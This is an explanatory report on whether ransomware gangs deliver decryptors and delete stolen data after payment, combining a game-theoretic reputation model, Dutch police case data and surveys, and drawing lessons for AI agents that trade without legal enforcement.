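# Do Ransomware Gangs Keep Their Promises, and What Does That Say About AI Agents That Trade Without Enforcement?

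## What a ransomware deal sells, and why no court stands behind it

Ransomware is malicious software that locks the files on a victim's computers so that criminals can charge for unlocking them. According to *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, around 2022 it also became normal practice for attackers to steal a copy of the victim's data and threaten to publish it. A victim who pays therefore buys two promises, one to hand over a working key and one to destroy the stolen data and keep it secret.

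Victims paid an average of $1,025,278 for these promises between July and September 2026, and a median of $400,000, according to *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), a quarterly report from Coveware, which handles ransomware incidents for victims. Eight years earlier the average was about $6,000, according to a negotiator's figure quoted in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025).

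### The sellers

A ransomware gang writes the software and runs the payment system and websites that go with it. Many gangs leave most of the break-ins to affiliates, outside attackers who use the gang's software and share the ransom with the gang. *Inside ransomware groups* (Phipps and Nurse, 2026) reviewed 551 sources on three of the largest gangs and found that each paid affiliates differently. BlackCat gave them up to 90% of each ransom, LockBit let them collect the money themselves and pass on 20%, and Conti paid a set wage. The Gentlemen, a newer gang, also offers 90%, and *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026), Check Point Research's analysis of the gang's leaked chats, reports that several affiliates often work on the same victim and split that share.

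These arrangements matter to the buyer because the person bargaining in the chat may not be the one who receives the money, and possibly neither of them controls the stolen files. In the Medusa gang, the developers sometimes negotiate for newer affiliates and leave more experienced ones to bargain for themselves, according to *#StopRansomware* (2025), an advisory from the US agencies CISA, FBI and HHS, last updated in August 2026.

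Victims know a gang by its brand, the name it attacks under, and they attach its record to that name. RUSI counts distinct brands among the business changes that made modern ransomware profitable, partly because a known name helps establish trust in a negotiation. Each large gang also runs a leak site, a public web page where it names victims and publishes the data of those who do not pay. The site also advertises the brand, because anyone can see there that the gang carries out its threats. But gangs can drop a brand. Phipps and Nurse trace BlackCat back to two earlier names, DarkSide and BlackMatter, and Conti to a predecessor that attacked as Ryuk. A victim who finds no bad record under a name may be dealing with an old gang that has just changed its name.

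### From the ransom note to the payment

Medusa's attacks show the usual order of events. The attackers first copy the victim's files to their own servers. They then run a program that shuts down backup and security services, deletes the snapshots Windows keeps for recovery, and encrypts the files with AES-256, a standard cipher that nobody can break by guessing the key. Last, the program leaves a ransom note with a 48-hour deadline for getting in touch, through a live chat on Tor, a network that hides its users, or through an encrypted messaging service. If the victim doesn't respond, the attackers phone or email them.

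The ransom note need not contain a price. Akira, another large gang, gives each victim only a code and a Tor address, and names a sum after the victim makes contact, according to CISA and FBI's separate advisory on that gang, *#StopRansomware* (2024). Meurs and colleagues attribute the practice to the effort of bargaining. An attacker who expects a small ransom does better to post a fixed price, whereas a wealthy victim is worth hours of negotiation. Medusa's attackers look up a victim's published revenue before they set the demand.

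Meurs and colleagues collected 237 negotiation transcripts from 23 gangs. In one, a representative of the Akira gang first says that a list of the stolen data is in preparation. A few messages later, the representative says that the gang took no data and asks for $1,000,000 to decrypt the files. To prove that the gang can decrypt them, the representative offers to unlock two or three files if the victim uploads them. The victim asks again what data the gang holds, and the representative repeats that it has none. So the victim has mainly the gang's word even for what was stolen, unless the victim's own network logs settle the question.

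Then the two sides haggle. In one negotiation from the leaked Gentlemen material, the gang started at $250,000 and accepted $190,000. Medusa's attackers offer a lower rate for quick payment, and for $10,000 they will add a day to the countdown on the leak site. Among the 237 transcripts, no victim who stopped within ten messages paid, while close to half of those who exchanged more than a hundred messages did. This probably reflects which victims keep talking more than any effect of talking, since a victim with good backups has little reason to stay in the chat.

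Many victims hire a professional negotiator, who may remember how a given gang treated earlier clients. In a separate set of 481 attacks, Meurs and colleagues found that victims who used an incident-response firm were much more likely to negotiate and more likely to be offered a discount.

If the two sides agree, the victim sends cryptocurrency, usually Bitcoin, to an address the gang supplies. No bank is involved that could reverse the transfer. BlackCat reportedly gave a discount to victims who paid in Monero, which has stronger privacy protections. This suggests that the gang was willing to accept less money to be harder to trace.

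Once the victim pays, the gang is supposed to send a decryptor, meaning the key and a program that applies it to the locked files. It is also supposed to destroy its copy of the data and keep the victim's name off the leak site. Almost every gang offers paying victims this last service, either by withholding the announcement or by taking it down, according to GuidePoint Security's *Q3 2025 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2025).

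### A promise the buyer can check and a promise the buyer cannot

The promise to supply a working decryptor is about as easy to check as any promise in commerce. The victim runs the program and can see within hours whether the files open. Before payment, the gang can decrypt sample files to show that it holds a key, though this doesn't show that it will hand the key over. If the gang takes the money and sends nothing, both the victim and the negotiator the victim hired will know.

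The victim cannot, however, verify that the gang has kept its deletion promise, which is to destroy the stolen data and keep it secret. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and no test the victim can run will show how many copies exist or who has them. The gang can send a video or log of the deletion, but it could have made either one while keeping a second copy on another disk.

Instructure, the company behind the Canvas teaching platform, faced this situation in May 2026. A group named ShinyHunters said it had stolen Canvas data (6.65 terabytes, according to the German broadcaster DW) and threatened to publish records concerning nearly 9,000 schools and 275 million people. Instructure announced an agreement without saying whether it had paid. It said it had the data back, along with "shred logs" as digital confirmation that the hackers had destroyed any remaining copies, but conceded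 that it had no way to be sure, according to OPB's *Deal reached with hackers to delete data* (2026).

ShinyHunters promised on its leak site that after an agreement "the data is deleted and you will not be listed on this site". The Australian news outlet Cyber Daily found that the group had removed every reference to Instructure and the schools. People outside the group could confirm that the listing was gone, but not that the data had been deleted. CISA, the FBI and HHS warn that Medusa's victims cannot verify even the removal of their data from its site.

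The difference grows with time. A gang keeps its decryption promise once, by sending a file, but it has to keep the deletion promise for as long as the data could hurt somebody, which for medical or legal records may be decades. The temptation to break that promise also lasts, because stolen records have other buyers, whereas a key is useful only to the victim whose files it opens. Medusa advertises the data for sale while the countdown is still running, so someone else may already have a copy by the time the victim pays. RUSI points out that storage is cheap and that Leak Bazaar, a criminal marketplace for data from ransomware attacks, opened in March 2026. Gangs used to lack the staff and the English to sift through what they had stolen. At least one, FulcrumSec, has now used a language model to search stolen files for leverage against a victim, and if that becomes common, old data will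 be worth more to whoever kept it.

A gang may be unable to deliver what it has sold. In June 2026 a new group, Icarus, stole customer records from the software company Klue, and somebody reportedly paid to have the data deleted. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), it then emerged that a separate criminal group had kept the victims' names and samples of the data. The victims would therefore have remained exposed even if Icarus had deleted every copy it held.

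In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's clients who faced a threat over stolen data alone paid, a historically low share. Coveware says this is because a company that can restore its systems would be buying only an unverifiable promise, and because paying seldom releases it from its legal duty to notify the people affected. Some law firms have still paid large sums in the hope of keeping sensitive client records private.

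### Why nobody can sue

A customer cheated by an ordinary seller can dispute the card charge, complain to a regulator or go to court. Most never do, but sellers know they could. A ransomware victim has none of these options, and the structure of the deal makes that worse.

One side has to go first, and the victim pays before getting the key because it has the weaker bargaining position. A gang that sent the key in advance would lose its leverage and have to trust the victim to pay for something already delivered.

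The victim also does not know who received the money. Even inside Conti, staff dealt with one another under pseudonyms. The FBI found that after one Medusa victim paid, a second member of the operation got in touch, claimed that the negotiator had stolen the ransom, and demanded half of it again for the "true decryptor". The three agencies could not tell whether this was a planned extra round of extortion or a quarrel inside a disorganised gang. The victim cannot tell either, and in both cases has nobody in charge to complain to.

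Identifying the attackers would be of limited help to a victim trying to enforce the deal. Phipps and Nurse found that all three gangs in their study had Russian origins and spared Russia and its allies, so their victims were in countries whose courts have little reach over them. Police have arrested LockBit members in the United States, Canada, Poland and Ukraine, but prosecutors charge gang members with extortion whether or not the decryptor worked. Criminal law therefore gives a gang no particular reason to keep its side of the bargain.

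The gang cannot sue either. A court will not enforce a contract for extortion money, and suing would mean admitting the crime. The gang seldom needs a court, since it collects before it delivers and can enforce its other terms by threatening to leak the victim's data. Conti threatened that if a victim published the negotiation chats, it would leak that victim's data, even after payment, and possibly another victim's data as well. The victim has no comparable leverage, except the chance to tell other people how the gang behaved.

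### The same problem for AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions, such as buying and selling, with little human direction. Most purchases that agents make today go through card networks, online platforms and firms that a customer can sue, so we can learn little about them from ransomware. If an agent books a hotel room that doesn't exist, its user can reverse the charge or pursue the booking company, much as if the user had made the booking by hand.

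Ransomware is more relevant to agent trades without enforcement, in which a cheated trader cannot identify the other side, sue it or make it refund the money. For example, an agent might pay in cryptocurrency for a set of data from a seller it knows only as an account opened that morning. Or it might send a confidential document to another agent for translation, on the understanding that the other agent will keep no copy. The buyer can check the data, as a ransomware victim can test a key. But it is as hard to establish whether the translator kept the document as whether ShinyHunters kept the Canvas records. Identity systems that tie an agent to its past conduct, and escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until delivery, might make some of these trades enforceable.

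Human criminals have run a market without enforcement for years, with large sums at stake, and leaks and police work have exposed parts of it. RUSI sees little evidence so far that AI has changed how extortionists operate, so the record mainly shows how people decide whether to keep their word to strangers who cannot punish them. Some do send the decryption key, which raises the question of what makes a promise worth keeping when nobody can enforce it.

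## When returning the files pays: the reputation model

Once a gang has the ransom, sending the decryptor earns it nothing more from that victim. Any reason to send it has to come from later victims, who may hear what happened and use that to decide whether to pay. *Ransomware and Reputation* (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019) treats this as a repeated game, a mathematical model in which the same kind of deal is made many times. Most other models of the time covered a single attack. For example, *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez Castro and Cartwright, 2019) adapted a model of kidnapping whose basic version leaves out the possibility that the gang takes the money and returns nothing.

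### The game

In each period the gang attacks one new victim. The victim knows the value v she places on her files. The gang knows only the share q(v) of victims who value their files at more than v. It demands a ransom r and does not negotiate. The victim pays or refuses, and the gang then returns the files or doesn't.

Returning files costs the gang an amount c, which covers matching the payment to the right victim, sending the key and, above all, helping victims whose files won't open. Cartwright and Cartwright stress this help because a victim who receives a key but can't recover her files won't think the gang kept its promise. If c were zero, the gang would lose nothing by returning files.

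A victim pays the ransom r when it is less than βv, where v is the value of her files and β is the probability she puts on getting them back if she pays. If victims trust the gang completely, β is 1 and the share who pay is q(r), the share whose files are worth more than the ransom.

The gang values future income less than income today, and the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much less. A dollar expected next period is worth δ dollars now, a dollar the period after is worth δ², and so on. Each period is one attack, not one year. A gang that hits a new victim every week and values money a year away at half its face value has a δ of about 0.987. A δ of 0.9 would therefore describe a very impatient gang, unless it attacked very rarely.

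### When cheating costs nothing, and when it costs everything

Suppose first that victims' belief β does not depend on what this gang has done before. Sending the decryptor then costs the gang c and gains it nothing, so the gang never sends it. Victims who understood this would set β to 0 and refuse to pay, and the trade would collapse.

At the other extreme, a single default (taking the money and returning nothing) ends all trust, and no victim pays that gang again. Game theorists call such an unforgiving rule a grim trigger. The gang has just received r and has to choose. If it keeps the files locked, it has r and no future income. If it returns them, it has r − c now and stays in business. In each later period a share q(r) of victims pay, and each payment leaves r − c after costs, so an average period brings in q(r)(r − c). Adding up those periods with their discounts, δ + δ² + δ³ and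 so on, gives δ/(1 − δ). Returning the files is therefore worth

r − c + q(r)(r − c) · δ/(1 − δ)

and it beats keeping r when c is no larger than the last term. Solved for δ, the condition is

δ ≥ c / (q(r)(r − c) + c).

The ransom already in hand drops out of the comparison, because the gang keeps it either way. By cheating, the gang saves only c, the trouble of helping the victim, and a gang that has just collected ten million dollars has no more to gain from cheating than one that has collected ten thousand, if the help costs the same. (Cartwright and Cartwright write the share who pay as q(rβ). Their own payment rule implies q(r/β), since otherwise less trust would mean more payers, but the two are equal when β is 1.)

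Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware Negotiation*, find the same two outcomes in a model of a single deal. Without a working reputation system, the victim refuses to pay and the gang destroys the files. With one, the victim pays any ransom she can afford that is below the value of her files, and the gang returns them, as long as the trust it would gain by delivering and lose by cheating outweighs the cost. They suggest that an insurer, an online forum or a blockchain could keep the record of gangs' behavior. Their model assumes a value for the gang's good name as part of its payoff, while Cartwright and Cartwright derive that value from future ransoms.

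### Worked numbers

The simplest example sets q(r) = 1 − r. The value victims place on their files is then spread evenly from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest value and all amounts are fractions of it. The ransom that earns a trusted gang the most is (1 + c)/2. If the most any victim would pay for her files is $1 million and returning them costs the gang $10,000, then c is 0.01, the best ransom is $505,000, and 49.5% of victims pay.

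*Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova, 2017) shows that a gang's best price is always one that most victims refuse if the share of payers falls in a straight line as the price rises. It also shows that a gang could find its best price by trial and error. Suppose 40% of victims pay $300 and each payment costs $10 to handle. Raising the price to $350 would lower profit if the share of payers dropped to 30%, but raise it if the share dropped only to 35%.

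At the best ransom, q(r) and r − c both equal (1 − c)/2, and the condition for returning files simplifies to

δ ≥ 4c/(1 + c)².

The threshold is about 0.04 for c = 0.01 and about 0.33 for c = 0.1. Cartwright and Cartwright give 0.02 for the first case, but their general formula, derived above, yields 0.04. The lower figure comes from a later line in the paper that omits q(r), as though every victim paid. The error doesn't affect their argument, because a gang with a δ of 0.04 would care about almost nothing beyond today's ransom, and nearly any gang is more patient than that.

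### Defaults that nobody hears about

These thresholds are low because the example assumes that every later victim learns of a default. Cartwright and Cartwright acknowledge that a real victim would find only snippets of information from personal contacts, forums and search engines. Their formula omits the chance of discovery, but adding it takes a single step.

Let d be the detection probability, the chance that a broken promise becomes known to future victims. A gang that cheats still saves c for certain, but it now loses its future income only with probability d. Returning files pays when c is no larger than d · q(r)(r − c) · δ/(1 − δ), and the threshold becomes

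δ ≥ c / (d · q(r)(r − c) + c).

With the same q(r) and the same best ransom, the smallest δ at which the gang returns files is as follows.

| Chance that a default becomes known (d) | Cost of returning files c = 0.01 | Cost of returning files c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The threshold approaches 1 as d falls towards zero, and no gang is that patient. Secrecy also does more harm when returning the files costs more. At c = 0.01, honesty can still pay for a gang that isn't especially patient, even if only one default in ten becomes known. At c = 0.1, the gang needs a δ of 0.83.

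A company that paid and got nothing has reason to keep quiet, because warning others means admitting both the payment and the loss. A negotiator who handles many cases can pass the warning on privately, which raises d.

### Gangs that expect to be shut down

Police raids, quarrels and arrests can end a gang's business whatever its record. If the gang survives from one attack to the next with probability s, it discounts income n attacks ahead by (δs)ⁿ instead of δⁿ, so it behaves like a less patient gang. With c = 0.1 and d = 0.1, a gang with a δ of 0.95 returns files if it is sure to survive. If it thinks it has a 15% chance of being out of business by the next attack, its effective δ falls to 0.81, just under the threshold, and it cheats.

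Gangs' lives seem to be getting shorter. In *Threat Actors Surge*, a market survey by the security company Black Kite, groups that first appeared between April and September 2025 had a median lifespan of 4.9 months, against 12.8 months for groups that appeared in the same months of 2024. If the risk of closure is constant, a group with a median lifespan of 4.9 months has about a 0.87 chance of surviving any given month. If it attacks one victim a month and faces the 0.83 threshold, it needs a δ of at least 0.96 for honesty to be profitable. If it attacks one a week, its chance of surviving to the next attack is about 0.97, and a δ of 0.86 is enough. A busy gang therefore has more reason to deliver than an occasional one with the same life expectancy. These figures probably overstate the risk of closure for the people involved, because a gang whose name disappears may be operating under a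 new one.

Slantchev's lecture notes, *Game Theory* (2004), show how a known last round destroys cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Both cheat in the last round because nobody can punish them afterwards. They therefore have no reason to cooperate in the round before, so they cheat there too, and so on back to the first round. Ransomware victims rarely know when a gang plans to close. If only the gang knows, it can return files until near the end and then take the last ransoms without returning anything.

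In the laboratory, people with some practice cooperate more when another round is more likely. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled experiments in which 2,415 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, knowing the probability that each game would continue. In a player's first game, an estimated 49% began by cooperating when the chance of another round was about one in ten, and 62% when it was about nine in ten. By the fifteenth game, those shares were 20% and 81%. The players could punish each other directly, which ransomware victims cannot do, so the experiments support the general point about patience more than any particular threshold.

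Closure may also depend on how the gang behaves. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo, 2024) studies games in which the players' actions affect the probability that the game ends for good. Luo finds that the risk of permanent exit can make a reputation worthless even to a very patient player whose every action is visible, though he also identifies conditions under which a reputation keeps its full value. Something similar could happen to a trusted gang. Cartwright and Cartwright argue that police should treat a ransomware strain with a good record as a greater threat, because it can last longer and earn more. If police follow that advice, a gang that reliably returns files becomes a more attractive target and loses part of the reward for honesty.

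### Victims who look at the last few payers

Few real victims would permanently distrust a gang after one bad report or ignore its record completely. As a middle case, Cartwright and Cartwright suppose that victims look at the last n people who paid and set β equal to the share who got their files back. Until n people have paid, victims keep their initial belief.

If n is 1, a single default takes β to zero and nobody pays again, so the grim-trigger threshold applies. If n is large, one default only lowers β from 1 to (n − 1)/n. The gang saves c but has to cut its ransom by the same small proportion until the default drops out of the sample. For any δ below 1, defaulting is profitable if n is large enough. With c = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, Cartwright and Cartwright's bound on the loss implies that a sample of 50 payers is large enough.

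That result might suggest that a gang should cheat now and then, so they tested the idea by simulation. In each run, a gang faced 1,000 victims, with q(r) = 1 − r and complete trust at the start, and they averaged the results of 1,000 runs. The gang returned files to each payer with a fixed probability w and adjusted its ransom to the current β. Because n defaults in a row would leave the gang with no payers and no way to repair its record, they also ran a version in which it always returned files when a default would have taken β below w.

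When c was 0.01 and the gang did not discount the future, profit rose steadily with w, so always returning files was best. This is because β settles at w in the long run. The best ransom is then w(1 + c)/2, the same share of victims pays as before, and the average profit per attack is w(1 − c)²/4. A gang that returns files to half its payers therefore earns half as much as one that returns them to all.

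The result changed when c was 0.1 and δ was 0.9. Except when n was 2, the gang did best by never returning files. Victims trusted it completely at first, and it collected full ransoms while they were still learning that it cheated. Each payer is worth 0.55 to a gang that always cheats and 0.45 to one that always returns files, and with these numbers cheating becomes more profitable once n reaches about 8. The trade-off was much the same when victims started with a β of 0.5, so the gain came from news spreading slowly, not from early victims being too trusting. Over a longer period, the gang that always returned files earned clearly more. Cartwright and Cartwright found no case where occasional cheating beat both always cheating and never cheating.

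### Victims who cannot tell gangs apart

If victims don't distinguish between ransomware gangs, each gang's conduct hardly affects how much they trust it. Among a hundred similar gangs, one that cheats saves all of c but bears only about a hundredth of the resulting loss of trust. Every gang has the same incentive to cheat, so victims gradually stop trusting any of them, even if each gang would have found honesty worthwhile had victims known it by name.

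Cartwright and Cartwright thought the market of 2019 lay somewhere between this case and that of a gang judged on its own record. They cited a 2018 survey in which about half of the victims who paid recovered their data, but they noted that the figure could mean either that half the gangs always delivered or that every gang delivered half the time. Only in the first case would it help a victim to look up the gang's name. (In the later police files that Meurs and colleagues studied, most payers did receive a key, and they read this as support for the model's prediction that repeated cheating is rare.)

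A gang with a good record therefore wants a name that victims can find with a search engine, and its rivals want to use that name too. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues report that two later strains, Power Worm and TeslaCrypt 2, copied the ransom note of CryptoWall, which had a reputation for returning files. A victim who paid because of that note was relying on a different gang's record. If the copycat didn't return the files, CryptoWall's reputation could suffer too.

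Police can use the same reasoning to attack the business, since publicising a gang's defaults lowers β for everyone it attacks next. But Cartwright and Cartwright point out that if a gang usually returns files, portraying it as unreliable persuades some victims to give up data they could have recovered, for the benefit of people the gang would have attacked later.

### A gang that always keeps its word

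In an appendix, Cartwright and Cartwright use an idea from older work on reputation to explain why one default should destroy trust completely. Luo traces the idea to 1982 models of a chain store facing a series of new competitors, who cannot rule out that the store will fight every one of them, whatever the cost. Economists call a player who sticks to one course regardless of the incentives a commitment type.

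In the ransomware version, victims think a gang may be one of two types. The first type can return files at no cost, so it always does and in effect acts as the commitment type. The second has a positive cost of returning files and would cheat if it could do so unnoticed. Victims cannot tell which type they face, and they initially assign probability z to the first.

If the gang that finds it costly to return files is patient enough, it imitates the committed gang by returning every file. Victims expect to get their files back and do, so they never learn which kind of gang they are paying. If the gang is impatient, it cheats its first payer. The committed gang would never do this, so victims correctly conclude that this gang will cheat again. They can then follow a grim trigger, refusing ever to pay it again, without any wish to punish it.

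The first payer has only z to go on, so the gang has to ask her for less than it can ask later victims. It accepts the lower ransom to start a record of returning files. If z is a half, its first demand is about half what it can charge once it has returned her files.

A gang may never start to build a record. Suppose that returning files costs both kinds of gang something, however little, and that victims expect nothing back. Then no victim pays, and no gang has a reason to return files to one who does, because doing so would not change anyone's mind, so the expectations sustain themselves. Patience and publicity can make an unenforceable promise worth keeping, but they don't guarantee that anyone will believe it in the first place.

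### What the model leaves out

Apart from that appendix, Cartwright and Cartwright assume a rule for how victims form beliefs and work out only how the gang should respond. The threshold may therefore not apply to real victims, who may put great weight on one alarming news story, or pay without looking anything up because their business would otherwise fail within the week.

The model also allows only one deal per victim, so it probably understates the gain from cheating. A gang that withholds the decryptor can demand more money. If it expects to collect a further amount x, the gain from cheating is c + x, and the threshold rises to (c + x)/(q(r)(r − c) + c + x). If c is 0.01 and the gang can extract another half of the ransom, the fraction demanded a second time in the Medusa case, the threshold rises from 0.04 to about 0.52.

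The model also leaves out stolen data. Cartwright and Cartwright wrote before gangs routinely stole copies of victims' files, and the gang in their model makes only one promise, to return the files. Later work has modelled threats to sell or publish the data. For the promise to delete stolen data, d may be close to zero, because a victim can seldom tell when the gang has broken it.

Finally, the model represents the gang as a single actor with one set of gains and losses. In practice, an affiliate may keep most of the ransom while the brand's owners bear most of the damage to its reputation. The affiliate can then gain by cheating even when the owners would lose heavily.

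### Five conditions

In the reputation model, a promise that no court will enforce is worth keeping only if several conditions hold at once. These conditions apply to any seller, including an AI agent.

1. The seller's record stays attached to one name, which others cannot easily copy and the seller cannot cheaply replace. If a gang can cheat, relaunch and find victims as trusting as before, it loses only the cost of the relaunch.

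2. Future customers hear about defaults, and hear soon enough to act on the news. A slow warning is worth little against a seller who plans to be gone before it spreads.

3. The seller cares about later sales and expects to be around to make them. For an agent this depends on how long its operator keeps it running under the same identity, as well as on any goal it has of its own.

4. Keeping the promise is cheap compared with the income that a good name brings. The cost includes whatever the seller could have earned by breaking the promise, such as a second ransom.

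5. The seller is able to do what it promised. Cartwright and Cartwright assume that a gang can always return the files if it is willing to spend c. A gang whose software has damaged the files beyond repair cannot return them at any price, and neither can one whose partner has disappeared with the key. To the victim, failure and fraud look the same.

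## Dutch police files: how often a paid-for key arrives

Ransomware victims seldom announce that they paid, and even fewer describe what they got for the money. Tom Meurs, who works for the Dutch police, and his colleagues used records that outsiders normally don't see. One member of the team had full access to the force's ransomware files and to the reports of a firm that helps victims recover.

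The police supplied records of 525 attacks reported between January 2019 and January 2023, and the firm supplied records of 116 incidents. The team removed duplicates, failed attacks and attacks on private individuals, which left 481 attacks on organisations. The victim paid in 119 of these (24.7%). Everything the team reports about what happened after payment comes from the case files. It used the 237 negotiation chats described earlier only for the number of messages, the size of the demand and discount, and whether the victim paid.

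### What the payers received

Three of the 119 payers (2.5%) never received a decryptor. One was a small or medium-sized company and two were large organisations. None had complete backups, and in each case the attackers broke off contact as soon as they had the money.

Eight more (6.7%) received a decryptor that came late, worked only in part or did not work at first. Some keys decrypted only certain file types, and others restored the files but left machines that would not start. At least nine payers (7.6%) faced a further demand. Usually the attackers claimed that the first payment had covered only some of the servers, or they invented a new fee.

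Some victims with a faulty decryptor may also have faced a further demand, but Meurs and colleagues don't say how many did. Depending on the overlap, 12 to 20 payers (10% to 17% of the total) had some trouble on record. The rarest problem was a gang taking the ransom and disappearing.

The team also found that 17 of the 481 organisations (3.5%) suffered another ransomware attack. Two had refused to pay and then restored their backups onto systems they had not fully cleaned, so the infection returned within days. The other 15 suffered a new attack much later, in most cases after more than a year. Some of these had paid the first time and some had not, so paying probably made little difference. No victim who paid suffered another attack within a year. However, the files end in January 2023, so they don't cover a full year after payment for anyone who paid in 2022.

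### Bargaining after the payment

In one case from 2020, the attackers at first kept only part of their promise. They had deleted a manufacturer's backups and demanded €38,000. The two sides settled on €22,000 within a day and the manufacturer paid, but it received only one of the three keys it needed. Instead of offering more money, it told the attackers how much non-delivery would damage their reputation, and they released the other two keys. (Meurs and colleagues altered all the sums slightly to protect the victims.)

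This case comes closer than any other in the paper to showing the reputation model at work. The victim warned the attackers that cheating would hurt their reputation, and they then gave away something they could have tried to sell. But one case is not enough to rule out that they sent an incomplete package by mistake and corrected it when the victim complained.

Other attackers did demand a second payment. Another manufacturer paid €6,000 in 2020, and the attackers immediately asked for €4,500 more, which it paid to unlock everything. A third victim paid €24,000 for three servers, was told the remaining four would cost €32,000, and settled for a further €10,000. The second payments added 75% and 42% to the first ransoms. In the reputation model, extra income of that size means a gang must be much more patient for honesty to be more profitable.

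The most extreme demand came in 2021. A company with annual revenue between €100 million and €1 billion, and no backups, paid €10,000. The attackers then said the price was €10,000 per server and asked for about €1.3 million. The company refused and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery, roughly two to three times the new demand and at least twenty times what most of the other victims described here had paid. The attackers may have set a low standard price and realized too late who the victim was. Because they had already gone back on one price, the company had little reason to believe the next would be final.

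Almost all the victims who faced a further demand had no usable backups. Attackers seem to have asked for more when the victim had no other way to recover the data, as one would expect if they weighed the extra money against the damage to their reputation. The overall rate of 7.6% therefore probably understates the risk for a victim with no backups.

### How far to trust three cases in 119

Three cases of non-delivery among 119 payers are too few to fix the rate precisely, and a standard 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 7.2%. If the true rate were at either end of that range, a count as far from the expected number as three would occur only one time in forty. The same calculation gives about 3% to 13% for late or faulty decryptors, 3.5% to 14% for further demands, and up to 3% for another attack on a payer within a year.

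These intervals allow only for chance, and the files are not a random sample. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that Dutch organisations report roughly 40% of ransomware attacks to the police. They think police files contain too many large or regulated organisations and too few victims who knowingly broke the law, for example by paying a gang under sanctions. The recovery firm's clients could afford professional help. The team therefore considers its findings most applicable to well-resourced victims and prominent gangs, although the files also include some small extortions, with ransoms of €6,000 and €10,000.

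The reporting bias could run in either direction. A company that paid and got nothing may keep quiet out of embarrassment, or it may go to the police because it has nothing left to protect, while a company that got its files back would rather forget the attack.

If cheated victims are half as likely as other payers to appear in the files, the true rate of non-delivery is about 5%. If they are a fifth as likely, it is about 11%. For half of all payers to get nothing, cheated victims would have to be 39 times less likely to appear than other payers. Underreporting could plausibly multiply the rate several times, but it could hardly raise it to half.

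The files are also incomplete. A company may report an attack, pay later and never tell the police the outcome. The researchers identified failures by searching the records for complaints, so they counted payers with no recorded complaint as having had no trouble. They therefore call their figures for decryptor failures probable lower bounds. If the files recorded the outcome for only half of the payers, the rate of non-delivery would double to about 5%.

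Meurs and colleagues conclude that attackers mostly honour ransom agreements, probably to protect their reputations. The counts support the claim about behaviour much better than the claim about motive. The team could not measure the attackers' reputations, and its case studies do not name the gangs. The three defaults may have come from attackers with no reputation to protect, or from an established gang that sometimes cheats. Attackers might also send keys simply because doing so takes almost no effort. The police cannot share the files, so nobody outside the team can check the results.

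The market has changed since January 2023. In the second quarter of 2026, the largest entry in Coveware's ranking of attackers was "Lone Wolf", a category rather than a gang, with 17% of cases. Two of the four named groups below it, The Gentlemen and DragonForce, were new to the list. Such attackers have little or no record to protect, so non-delivery could now be more common than the Dutch files suggest.

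### Why surveys look worse

Surveys of companies are less encouraging. CyberEdge, a research firm, questioned 1,200 IT security staff in 17 countries about attacks in 2017, and ITPro reported the result in *Cyber criminals only honour half of ransomware payments*. Ducklin's *Ransomware*, an article for the security company Sophos, describes what payers told the company in 2021. ITPro's *Four in five ransomware victims suffer repeat attacks* reports another survey, which distinguished full from partial recovery.

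The insurer Hiscox has surveyed businesses about ransomware in several years. The Star's *Companies hit by ransomware often targeted again, research says* (2022) covers one of these surveys, and TechRadar covers a later one of nearly 6,000 businesses. Rubrik, a data-security company, polled more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, according to TechRadar's *A shocking number of businesses aren't getting their data back*. In the most recent survey here, the email-security company Proofpoint (2026) questioned 953 security professionals in 12 countries in March and April 2026. TechRadar's *Bad news — paying a ransomware demand might cause hackers to come back* gives a fuller breakdown of the respondents to that survey who paid.

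Coveware's records of its own cases, which MSSP Alert summarised for the last quarter of 2019, are more like the police files. In the table, a dash means the source doesn't give that figure.

| Source | Payers who got nothing | Payers who got everything back | Payers who faced a second demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police and recovery-firm files, 2019–2022 (Meurs and colleagues) | 2.5% (no decryptor) | – | 7.6% |
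| Coveware cases, late 2019 (MSSP Alert) | 2% (no working decryptor) | – | – |
| Sophos survey, 2021 (Ducklin) | 4% | 8% | – |
| Survey with full and partial recovery (ITPro) | 3% | 51% | – |
| Proofpoint survey, 2026 (TechRadar) | 2% (never regained access) | – | 37% |
| Rubrik survey (TechRadar) | – | 16% of those who received a decryptor | – |
| Hiscox survey, 2022 (The Star) | – | 59% | – |
| Later Hiscox survey (TechRadar) | up to 40% | – | nearly a third |
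| CyberEdge survey, 2018 (ITPro) | 51% "lost their data" | 49% "recovered their data" | – |

In five of the seven sources that count payers who got nothing, the share is between 2% and 4%, even though one of the five uses police files, one uses figures from a negotiating firm and three use questionnaires. The 2021 Sophos survey included roughly 350 payers, so its 4% is well within the range consistent with the Dutch files.

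CyberEdge's 51% is far outside that range, probably because the survey sorted companies into only two groups, those that recovered their data and those that lost it. A company that restored nine files in ten could truthfully have chosen either. Among companies that refused to pay, 87% recovered their data. Paying cannot have made recovery harder, so the gap exists mostly because companies with good backups had no need to pay.

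The later Hiscox result is harder to explain. Only 60% of payers regained all or part of their data, and the sample must have included well over a thousand payers, so chance cannot account for the gap. Some may have paid only to keep stolen files secret and had no locked files to regain. That is a guess, and this survey remains the strongest evidence that the Dutch figure is too low.

Full recovery rates range from 8% to 59%. In the Sophos survey, 96% of payers got some data back, but about a third recovered less than half of their data, and about half lost more than a third of it. A gang can send every payer a decryptor and still leave most of them with missing files, so a survey that counts only complete recoveries as successes would classify most of those payments as failures.

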